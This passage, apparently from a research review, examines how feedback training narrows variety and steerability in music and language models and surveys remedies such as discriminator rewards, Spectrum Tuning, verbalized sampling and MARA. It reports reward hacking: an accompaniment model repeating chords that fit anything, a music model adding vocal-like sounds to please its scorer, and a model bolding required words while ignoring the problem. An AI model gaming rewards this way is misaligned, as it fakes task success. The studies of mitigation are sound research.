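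The measured effect also depends on which network supplies the embeddings. For one generator, MusicGen-medium, selecting from 32 candidates reduced the Fréchet distance from 0.41 to 0.37 with CLAP embeddings, but raised it from 3.88 to 4.60 with embeddings from MERT, another music network.

Other runs by Ziv and colleagues suggest that preference training does not have to move a model far from real music. When they dropped the rule that winners must lead on every reward, predicted enjoyment still rose from 6.90 to 7.43, compared with 7.55 under the rule. The Fréchet distance was 0.76, almost the same as at the start. Training on 32,000 human-judged pairs raised the distance only to 0.82. The strict choice of winners probably accounts for much of the drift in the main result.

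### Clear cases of narrowing

The piano project SMART provides more direct evidence. Jonason and colleagues trained a small model that writes notes rather than audio. They turned its pieces into sound, scored them for predicted enjoyment with Audiobox Aesthetics, and used the scores as the reward for 200 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department rated the tuned model's pieces about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than those from the model before tuning.

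After feedback training, individual pieces had a wider range of pitch and loudness, but the number of notes varied less from piece to piece. The original model sometimes wrote very few notes, while the tuned model's pieces clustered around 70 notes each. Training can therefore increase variety within pieces while reducing it between them, and a reward model that scores one clip at a time can encourage only variety within a piece.

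Jonason and colleagues then removed the KL penalty and trained for 1,000 steps. Predicted enjoyment rose further. They also averaged 1,000 piano rolls, which are charts of the pitches played at each moment, and found distinct patterns where a varied set of pieces would have produced a blur. This is good evidence that the model lost diversity across prompts, although they did not measure the size of the loss, and the 14 listeners rated only the moderately tuned model.

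In live accompaniment, where a model chooses chords without knowing what the person improvising the melody will play next, a loss of diversity affects the player immediately. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, explain that supervised training works poorly because written scores rarely contain mistakes or recoveries from them. Reinforcement learning lets the model make mistakes and practice recovering. But when it was rewarded for fitting the melody, the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. The musicians felt less in control because the accompaniment no longer responded much to what they played.

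Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus was enough to prevent this, so Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from real ones. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a sequence is real, the model earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D). With equal numbers of real and generated examples, a perfect discriminator would give D = p_real / (p_real + p_model), where the two probabilities are how often real musicians and the model produce the sequence. The extra reward then becomes

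log( 1 + p_real / p_model )

If a chord sequence makes up 1% of real accompaniments but 50% of the model's, its reward is only 0.02. The reward rises to 0.69 if the model uses the sequence 1% of the time, and to 2.40 at 0.1%. The more the model uses a sequence relative to real music, the smaller the reward. This is similar to dividing rewards by frequency, which preserved both endpoints in Sinha and colleagues' grid, except that here the proportions come from real music.

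A discriminator that learns too fast would reject everything the model plays, giving it no guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore pause the discriminator's training whenever the model's recent average reward from it is 1.0 or less. They tested the system in simulation and with 12 expert musicians, and reported more varied chords, better harmony, faster adaptation and a stronger sense of control than with reinforcement learning alone.

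### Rewarding variety directly

*DRAGON* (2025) describes a method that can reward a whole batch of music for its diversity. When the only reward was the Vendi score of CLAP embeddings, a measure of diversity, that score rose by 41% over 2,185 test clips, but the music became distorted and less pleasant. Choosing at random between the diversity reward and an aesthetic reward at each training step improved both rewards. The Vendi score was the training target as well as the test, so the gain may overstate how much more variety a listener would hear.

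Later in 2024, Geoffrey Cideron and others introduced diversity-rewarded distillation to address a loss of variety caused by classifier-free guidance rather than feedback training. Many generators use this guidance to improve quality. They make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference, which also reduces variety. Diversity-rewarded distillation trains MusicLM to imitate its own guided predictions without needing guidance, and also rewards it for producing different clips from one prompt. Developers can then choose a balance between quality and diversity after training by averaging the weights of a model trained for each.

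### A preference score that users can set

A model can also take the preference score as an input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, attached a TuneJury score to each of about 535,000 ten-second clips and trained a small flow-matching model to generate a clip from its description and score. At generation, the user can request a score s along with a text prompt, and guidance amplifies both:

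prediction = v(neither) + w · [ v(text, s) − v(neither) ]

Here v is the model's predicted direction from noise to music, and w is the guidance strength, which the researchers set to 4.

After this supervised training, raising the setting s from 0 to 2 raised the average TuneJury score from 0.16 to 0.47. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the best tenth of its own clips and gave it a short round of DPO-style training to improve text match. The finished model scored about 0.54 even at s = 0, higher than the earlier model at any setting, but the user's control no longer worked. Changing s anywhere between 0 and 6 moved the score by less than 0.05.

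The extra training had made a high score the default. One stage used only clips that had scored well, so it did little to train the model to keep distinguishing requests for high scores from requests for low ones. The comparison covers only the supervised model and the finished one, so it does not show which later stage disabled the control. Losing the control may matter little to a user who always wants the highest score, but it would matter more if the input represented something on which tastes differ, such as how experimental the music should be.

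A model asked for high-scoring music can also exploit flaws in the reward without any reinforcement learning. When Kim and colleagues used scores for full recordings, the model learned to add voice-like sounds to instrumental music, because TuneJury tends to score music with vocals higher. Scoring only the instrumental parts reduced the Fréchet distance from 0.515 to 0.337.

Ziv and colleagues tried a similar input, written as text in the prompt, such as "Audio quality is 8.24". A model that learned to use these prompts in base training, with no DPO, reached a production quality of 8.25 on a public benchmark when they asked for near-maximum scores. Their DPO model, which also used such prompts, reached 8.10. The model without DPO moved further from the reference music, with a Fréchet distance of 8.73, compared with 6.47 for the DPO model and 2.70 for the original model. So asking a supervised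 model for extreme scores can change its output as much as preference training does.

### Does preference training preserve diversity?

Herremans and Roy conclude in their November 2025 review that preference alignment improves quality and relevance while preserving diversity, but they give no diversity measurements to support this. Their main example is MusicRL, whose developers did not measure diversity, and they give no diversity figure for DiffRhythm+, a song generator trained with DPO. They also say that Text2midi-InferAlign preserved diversity while improving text match by 29.4%, but that method searches for better outputs at generation time and leaves the model unchanged, so the result is not evidence about the effects of training.

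As a general claim, the conclusion conflicts with the piano and accompaniment results, in which training on a reward clearly reduced variety. It could still be true of models whose training stops early and keeps them close to their starting point, as MusicRL's did, but nobody has shown this for the large text-to-music models discussed here. The projects that measured diversity before and after training, such as DRAGON, were mostly trying to increase or protect it.

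Comparisons with supervised training are just as scarce. Ziv and colleagues made one by fine-tuning their model on only the winning clips. On the public benchmark, production quality fell from 7.08 to 6.91 and the rhythm became less steady, while DPO improved both. The supervised model's output stayed closer to the reference music, with a Fréchet distance of 3.38 against 6.47 for DPO, but these distances do not show which model was more varied.

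Fine-tuning a music model on its own best clips can also fail when repeated. In the TuneJury project, Kim and colleagues generated 900 clips, fine-tuned the model on the 90 with the highest scores, and ran this cycle three times. The average score rose from −0.26 to −0.10 in the first round, then fell to −0.22 in the second and −0.43 in the third. They suspect that each round started from a model with less varied output than the last, but they measured only the model's growing distance from reference music.

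Checking for such narrowing would take little extra work, since Ziv and colleagues already generated 16 clips per prompt to build their preference pairs. They could take the DPO model and the model trained to imitate the winning clips, generate 16 more clips per prompt from each, and compare the embeddings within each set to measure per-prompt diversity.

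## Does feedback training make a model easier or harder to steer?

Some image and music models became less responsive to users' requests after feedback training. Language models are the best-known example of the opposite effect, as they became much better at following instructions. But the same training can make other kinds of control harder, such as adapting a model to one person or getting outputs in chosen proportions.

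### Following instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors who judged the answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the base model GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT more often did the task it was given and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Supervised fine-tuning alone did better than GPT-3 with examples, and reinforcement learning improved the results further.

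InstructGPT was also easier than GPT-3 to steer toward either respectful or toxic text. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text, and about as toxic when the prompt asked for neither. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to the prompt rather than simply more polite.

More recent work separates the training stages. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new requirements that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They used the resulting test, IFBench, alongside the older IFEval. The table shows scores for versions of Ai2's Tülu 3 8B. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge rates general answer quality.

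| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same, then GRPO on checkable requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a preference reward added to GRPO | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Each stage made the model better at following the checkable requirements, but GRPO on those requirements alone lowered the overall quality of its answers. One prompt contained a problem about flower prices and required certain words, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and ignored the problem. Adding a preference reward restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on IFBench. The developer chose this balance between quality and following requirements during training, so a user of the finished model cannot change it.

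Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts, starting from the same SFT model. GRPO scored 85.8 on IFEval and DPO scored 76.9, but on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar requirements, the scores were closer, at 28.6 and 25.2. Much of GRPO's advantage was therefore on the kinds of requirement used in its training.

Training with rewards that don't measure instruction-following can make a model worse at it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, then gave them 420 problems that came with one to three requirements, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B met all the requirements 16.0% of the time. The figure fell to 7.9% after SFT on another model's long solutions and to 10.5% after GRPO without SFT. Adding a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer raised the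 GRPO figure to 14.5%. The same methods made much less difference to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

One likely cause is that long reasoning separates the request from the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Models comply even less often with requests about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that even the best open model it covers complied with fewer than a quarter. Reinforcement learning need not cause these losses, however. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used it to improve reasoning models' instruction following while maintaining their reasoning performance.

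### Adapting to examples

People often find it easier to show a model what they want than to describe it. To test how well models learn from such examples, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks involve one person's choices. For example, a model might see someone's answers to several survey questions and then have to predict their answer to the next one.

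The researchers compared the base and released chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats with each chat model and kept the best result. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Nearly all the others showed no significant change. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what chat models are trained on.

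On eight tests of general ability, the same procedure gave almost the opposite result. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Chat models can evidently still use examples to bring out skills they already have. In a task about one person's tastes, the examples may instead have to override the model's initial prediction of the answer.

Bayes' rule shows why a strong expectation is a problem. Suppose a user keeps choosing the shorter of two answers, and each choice is four times as likely from someone who prefers brevity as from someone who prefers detail. Then

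odds of preferring detail after n choices = starting odds / 4ⁿ

A model that starts at 4 to 1 odds for detail reaches even odds after one choice and 16 to 1 for brevity after three. A model that starts at 1,000 to 1 needs five choices to reach about even odds. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training creates strong expectations like the second model's, but they did not test this against other explanations, such as too much training on tasks with one right answer.

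The models' probabilities fit the explanation. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the chat version was only slightly less accurate than the base version (40.4% versus 42.1%), but it was far more confident when it was wrong. Its average loss was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base version, so it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of less than 2%, down from 22%.

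These comparisons do not show which training stage caused the decline, because the released chat models had undergone both SFT and feedback training. Results for Olmo 3 suggest that the stages can have different effects. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) describes a test that steers models by changing their internal activity instead of their prompts. In the Think line, the steering score was 4.2 after SFT, 1.2 after DPO and 6.4 after the final reinforcement learning. In the Instruct line, it fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.3 by the end of training. The base model scored zero, though, so this test measures something quite different from the ability to learn from examples.

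### Choosing at random on request

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether chat models can produce outputs in requested proportions, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked it to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, it gave the same number in 94.3% of 200 calls. For other random choices, the most common answer came up between 47% of the time (for a letter of the alphabet) and 97% of the time (for a number from 1 to 10).

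The percentages in the prompt affected the model's answers, but it always chose the option with the higher percentage instead of matching the requested proportions. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model always answered A, and when the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B.

Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. If the log-probabilities of the top two options differ by g, sampling at temperature T favors the top one by odds of exp(g/T) to 1. On some prompts g exceeded 14, and turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 16.5, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

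Jang and colleagues then looked for the source in models with public weights. They measured the total variation distance from the requested proportions, which is 0 for a perfect match, and averaged it over five targets. For successive versions of OLMo-2 it was:

| Stage | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

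Each stage made sampling worse, and DPO worsened it most. But sampling can also get worse without feedback training. Mistral 7B's chat version, which its developer describes as trained by SFT without RLHF, had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Further training on code, without instructions, did not harm a Qwen base model's sampling.

GPT-4o could state the requested proportions almost perfectly, but this took little more than copying them from the prompt. A survey test is more informative. The model answered 100 opinion questions as 100 different personas, and the average distance between its combined answers and real American responses was 0.46. When it was instead asked once per question to estimate the whole population's responses, the distance fell to 0.22. The model evidently had more information about the spread of opinion than its individual answers reflected.

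For 57% of the persona-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Each persona specified only six demographic attributes, so it represented many people who disagree. Its answers should therefore vary more than those of one real person, who may well hold a steady opinion.

A model's description of people's preferences can be stable and detailed but depend mostly on which model the user asked. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to assign probabilities to choices such as where a traveller would fly. Answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes than they did when the researchers changed the prompt for any one model.

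### Asking everyone the same questions

A model that doesn't know a user's preferences can ask about them. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model to do this. The model asked each simulated user five questions before another model wrote an answer, and the reward depended on how well that answer suited the user.

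In one medical example, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions. None of the three concerned anything those users cared about, and the model did not adjust its questions when they said so. On competition mathematics problems, when two users gave different replies to the same question, the trained model's next question differed 0% of the time, compared with 29% for the same model without this training.

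The collapse was less general than these examples suggest. On the other three sets of problems, the trained model's questions changed 21% to 28% of the time, about as often as the untrained model's. Training also made the final answers fit users much better, raising scores from 18% to 31% of the best possible score to between 55% and 76%. But the model had mostly learned what people tend to want, and on three of the four sets, asking nothing and assuming that every user had average preferences would have worked better.

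The GRPO model received one reward after all five questions, with no indication of which had helped. This may have made a fixed list that suited the average user easier to learn than a strategy that responded to each reply. Bose and colleagues' alternative learns from complete user profiles which preferences tend to go together, then chooses the question whose answer would reveal most about the user's other preferences. Its questions changed 39% to 62% of the time, and it reached 77% to 87% of the best possible score with only about 12,000 parameters. The GRPO model had access to the same preferences, but only through the users' replies and the final reward.

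### Training a model to adapt

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT in which each training sequence starts with a description of a source, such as one survey respondent or a set of poems, followed by many outputs from that source in random order. The loss counts only the outputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it minimizes the loss by giving each possible output the probability that the source would produce it. For each later output, it minimizes the loss by updating those probabilities based on the earlier outputs. Occasionally the description is missing, and the model has to predict from the earlier outputs alone.

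The researchers tuned the base models and tested them on new data sources. The tuned models adapted to examples about as accurately as the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurately in 3 and less accurately in 2. They matched requested distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma produced 40.5 distinct valid outputs per 100 attempts, while the base and chat versions each produced at most 6.2.

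SFT can preserve or improve steerability if its examples reward adapting. Training on Spectrum Suite data gave 21.8 distinct valid outputs, compared with 12.7 from an equal amount of data in the same format on tasks with known right answers. But the models trained on Spectrum Suite lost some control of another kind, often missing exact requirements such as "in five words". On general tests, they performed about as well as base models and worse than the chat versions.

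Users can also steer a model through a separate input. One approach labels training text with its attributes, so that a user can later request an attribute by supplying its label. The music model that took a preference score as input worked this way. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 844 features of meaning and builds them into base training. For each passage, the model receives a list of features that the passage will contain and some that it will not. The model learns to rely on this list because it provides information that the preceding text lacks.

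An ordinary model has to guess the kind of text it is in from the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) · P(f | text)

where the sum runs over the possible attributes f. A few sentences in the style of an online forum can therefore pull a formal document off course, because they change P(f | text). If the user sets f directly, that factor disappears. Castillo and colleagues also make the channel one-way, so the text cannot alter the control signal. Their three-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or to changes in their internal activity, and it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. It had no feedback training at all, only base training and SFT.

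### Setting a trade-off

Feedback training can offer a similar control if developers keep several rewards separate instead of merging them into one. Suppose one reward model scores detail, r₁, and another scores brevity, r₂. The user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1, and the model receives it as part of its input. During training, the developer varies w from prompt to prompt and scores each answer by w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂. With a KL penalty, the best distribution for each setting is

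π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( [w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y)] / β )

Imagine someone asking how vaccines work. The reference model is equally likely to give a full explanation, a short summary or a single sentence. Their scores for detail are 1, 0.6 and 0, and their scores for brevity are 0, 0.7 and 1. At β = 0.1, the user's setting has this effect:

| Weight on detail | Full explanation | Short summary | Single sentence |
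|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| w = 0.5 | 15.4% | 69.1% | 15.4% |
| w = 0.1 | 0.03% | 10.9% | 89.1% |

A student could set w to 0.9, and someone in a hurry could set it to 0.1. At each setting the model nearly always gives one kind of answer, but the user chooses which kind. If the developer had fixed w at 0.9, users would almost never get the single-sentence answer.

Developers can get a similar control by training one model on each reward and averaging their weights:

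θ = w · θ₁ + (1 − w) · θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' parameters. This needs only two training runs, however many settings users want. It can be expected to work because, if both models reach their optima, π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) is proportional to π_w(y), so averaging the models' log-probabilities would give exactly the distributions in the table. At w = 0.5, the short summary becomes the most common answer, although the detail model gives it only 1.8% of the time and the brevity model 4.7%. Picking one of the two models at random for each request would produce the short summary about 3% of the time.

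Averaging parameters only approximates averaging log-probabilities. The approximation should be close if the log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the parameters. Jang and colleagues' results give some indirect support for this. They moved two models part of the way from their base weights to their tuned weights, and sampling grew worse as they moved closer to the tuned weights. But a smooth change between a base model and its tuned version doesn't guarantee a useful compromise between two rewards.

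These controls work only for attributes that developers chose to label or reward, and later training can disable them, as it did with the music model's score setting.

### A narrow default or a loss of control?

Most of these tests compare models that differ in several ways at once. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolates the effect of training a model towards one point of view. It uses questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, where each answer reflects one side of a cultural difference. It measures which side the model chooses by default and whether it can choose either side when told to.

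The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 on new questions. Because the researchers trained one copy towards each side, the default starts at 50%.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows instructions towards both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% |
| After learning to recognise both sides | 90% | 95% |

SFT almost eliminated steerability on these multiple-choice questions. In most failures, the model also could not identify which answer matched the side described in the prompt, so it was not simply refusing. The researchers then trained the model to match answers to descriptions of the two sides, without asking it to adopt either. Steerability returned, while the model's default mostly stayed as SFT had left it. The prompts for this training were worded much like the steering prompts, which may have made the recovery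 easier.

Multiple-choice tests overstated the loss of steerability. The SFT models were also told to argue, in their own words, for the side they weren't trained on, and a judge rated their answers on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with that side. The average fell from 6.3 to 5.1, so the models still mostly argued for the side requested.

Feedback training had similar effects. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became almost completely one-sided at every value of β tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2, the strongest restraint, but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, the weakest. Measuring only default diversity would therefore have missed a large difference in how well the models followed instructions.

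The RLHF results are less clear. On multiple-choice questions, a weaker KL penalty again made steerability fall faster. In free text, how much steerability fell depended on the length of training, and models with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer than most of the others. Final scores in both directions averaged between 4.3 and 5.5, below the 5.85 after SFT. However, at some settings up to a third of the RLHF models' answers were too malformed to score, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF reduces steerability more than SFT does.

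A model can therefore have a narrow default and still be easy to control. If it writes rhymed poems unless someone asks for free verse, the default limits only the users who do not ask. Users lose control when the model keeps rhyming despite such a request. The same loss occurred when image models gave DivGenBench's different style prompts much the same look. Requests for a random choice or a realistic mix of opinions are harder to satisfy because the user needs varied outputs, and an instruction that only moves the model from one fixed answer to another does not provide them.

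## Can the lost variety in text be recovered?

Much of the lost variety can be recovered, at least in tests. Changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied without new training, while changing the reward or the training data can produce a model that gives more varied answers. These methods differ in the resources they require, and some increase variety only for a particular kind of request.

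### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature. At temperature T, each token's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. This makes good alternatives more likely, but also unsuitable tokens.

Suppose that at some point in a story, training has left a model with one usual word, one good alternative with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens with a probability of one in a billion each:

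| Temperature | Usual word | Good alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 99.6% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 90.7% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 0.2% | 75.8% |

The probability of the good alternative never exceeds about 0.3% at any temperature. If every position in a 200-token answer were like this one, nearly half of all answers would contain an unsuitable token at a temperature of 1.2, and almost all would at 1.5. Real positions differ, so the temperature at which text breaks down depends on how much probability the model assigns to unsuitable tokens.

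Many samplers discard unlikely tokens to prevent such errors, but this can also remove the good alternative. For instance, Karouzos and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. At a temperature of 1, this cutoff would leave only the usual word in the example.

Their measurements also suggest that temperature has a fairly small effect compared with training. Switching the Olmo 3 base model from its recommended sampling settings (temperature 1) to the study's (temperature 0.6) lowered its average embedding distance by 11%, while the first round of SFT in the Think line lowered it by 62%.

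### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. They change the prompt to ask a model for five responses, each with a probability, instead of one.

They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and that the typical reply depends on the form of the request. The typical reply to a request for a joke about coffee is one particular joke, while the typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones. If the request also asks for probabilities, they expect the reply to approximate the spread of jokes that the model learned in base training.

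In tests on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt, verbalized sampling raised diversity, measured by embedding distance, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. On poems, the base model for Tülu 3 70B had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts.

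Some of the gain comes from asking for a list. The table shows results for poems from four of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality of all the poems, including its own.

| Model | Diversity: single poem | Plain list | With probabilities | Quality: single poem | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
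| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

Asking for probabilities helped GPT-4.1 a lot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet not at all. In human ratings, probabilities added little to the variety of jokes but accounted for most of the improvement in poems. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 with plain lists and 3.01 with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

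The loss of quality also varies between models. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote worse poems when asked for several at once. Letting the model reason first raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's quality to 73.4, with a diversity of 29.4, but lowered GPT-4.1's quality further, to 60.5. Asking for poems in sets rather than one at a time produces about the same amount of text if the user wants 30 poems, but a user who wants only one has to generate five.

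Average distance can also miss repetition between replies. Suppose a model gives the same five jokes in each of six replies, and any two different jokes are equally far apart. Each of the 30 jokes then differs from 24 of the other 29, so the set scores 83% as high as 30 different jokes would, even though two users who ask for five jokes could receive the same five.

Counting distinct answers avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did so with 40 questions such as "Name a US state", drawing 100 answers to each in batches of 20. On average, verbalized sampling covered more of the valid answers than plain lists did, and nearly all its answers were correct.

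A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers for GPT-4o and 92.4% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6% and 89.3%. Much of the gap came from putting the instruction in the system prompt. Moving the plain request there lowered its coverage to 76.3% and 83.0%. With both instructions in the same place, asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and had mixed effects on GPT-4o. A user who wants a factual list therefore loses little by not asking for probabilities.

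### Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

The probabilities a model states are sometimes informative, but they are not reliable measures of uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each and averaged ten replies, the result was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12). This is a favourable case because the answers form a short, closed list and their frequencies are easy to count, whereas a joke has no comparable frequency to check against.

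Models tend to overstate their confidence in factual answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several guesses with probabilities reduced the error. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also found that stated probabilities were overconfident. Sampling ten answers and counting how often each appeared worked better for GPT-4.1-mini, but for GPT-5.4-nano the resulting frequencies were even more overconfident than the stated probabilities.

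Lost variety can make counts of a model's answers misleading. A collapsed model that gives the same answer ten times appears certain, even if it would state a wider distribution when asked. This may be why stated distributions often match a population better. On nine behavioural tasks, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they described the distribution than when researchers sampled individual answers. The same was true of GPT-4o's estimates of American opinion.

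Simulations can match a population more closely without predicting individuals much better. Zhang and colleagues had nine models play people deciding how much of a small payment to give to charity. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, which is 0 for a perfect match. The gap fell from 0.39 with ordinary prompts to 0.20 with verbalized sampling, and an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real dialogues reached 0.12. But the average error in predicting each person's donation barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.63. The closest match came from choosing among the candidate replies at random, ignoring their stated probabilities, although that version also let the model decide how many candidates to write.

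### Rewarding good answers that are unlikely

Developers can also change what training rewards. Under a KL penalty, equally rewarded outputs keep the proportions they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues turn that formula around and ask what rewards would make two good outputs, A and B, equally likely at the optimum. The condition is

r(B) − r(A) = β · log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) )

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) picks as an anchor a good output with high probability under the reference model. It then raises the rewards of less likely good outputs enough to offset their lower probability.

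Suppose the reference model gives A nine times out of ten and B one time in ten, both are correct and earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The optimum of ordinary training still favours A by 9 to 1. MARA adds 0.1 · log(9), or about 0.22, to B's reward. The optimum then multiplies B's reference probability by exp(1.22/0.1) and A's by exp(1/0.1). The extra factor for B is exp(2.2), or 9, which cancels A's lead and gives each output a probability of 50%.

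GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty and requires only a small change to existing training code.

MARA's results depend heavily on where the line between good and bad outputs is set. Every output above the line gets an equal share, regardless of its score. If B scored 0.9 and still counted as good, the condition would require raising its reward by 0.32 instead of 0.22, and B would again appear half the time. Long answers add another problem because their log-probabilities can differ by 50 or more. At β = 0.1, a difference of 50 gives the less likely answer a bonus of 5, far more than the original reward of 1. If a flawed reward model scores strange text above the line, training will strongly favour that text.

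Giving every output the same probability favors ideas that can be worded in more ways. If the model can word one idea in 1,000 good ways and another in 10, a uniform distribution over the wordings gives the first idea about 99% of the probability.

Inverse probability scaling works from the model's current behaviour instead of the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each outcome by the probability that the model now gives it, which they estimate from the group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach outcome A and four reach B, and both outcomes earn 1, each A earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B earns 1/0.25, or 4. As B becomes more common, its advantage disappears. In their simplified model, the number z that the model stores for outcome i changes at the rate

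dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ

which is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ. Each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, the outcomes appear 53% and 47% of the time, whereas the ordinary KL optimum at a small β can almost eliminate the second.

This correction acts throughout training, so it can reverse an accidental early lead. MARA changes the target but does not guarantee that training reaches it. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while inverse probability scaling covered all four and reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

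Proportional rewards work poorly for tasks with many mediocre answers. If 10 good answers earn 1 each and 1,000 weak ones earn 0.1 each, the good answers get only 9% of the probability. The method also needs outcomes that recur. Sixteen essays will almost certainly all differ in wording, so each would count as a separate outcome and the division would change nothing. To use the method on essays, a developer would first need to group the essays by meaning, and the result would depend on how well the grouping worked.

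### Choosing what the model learns from

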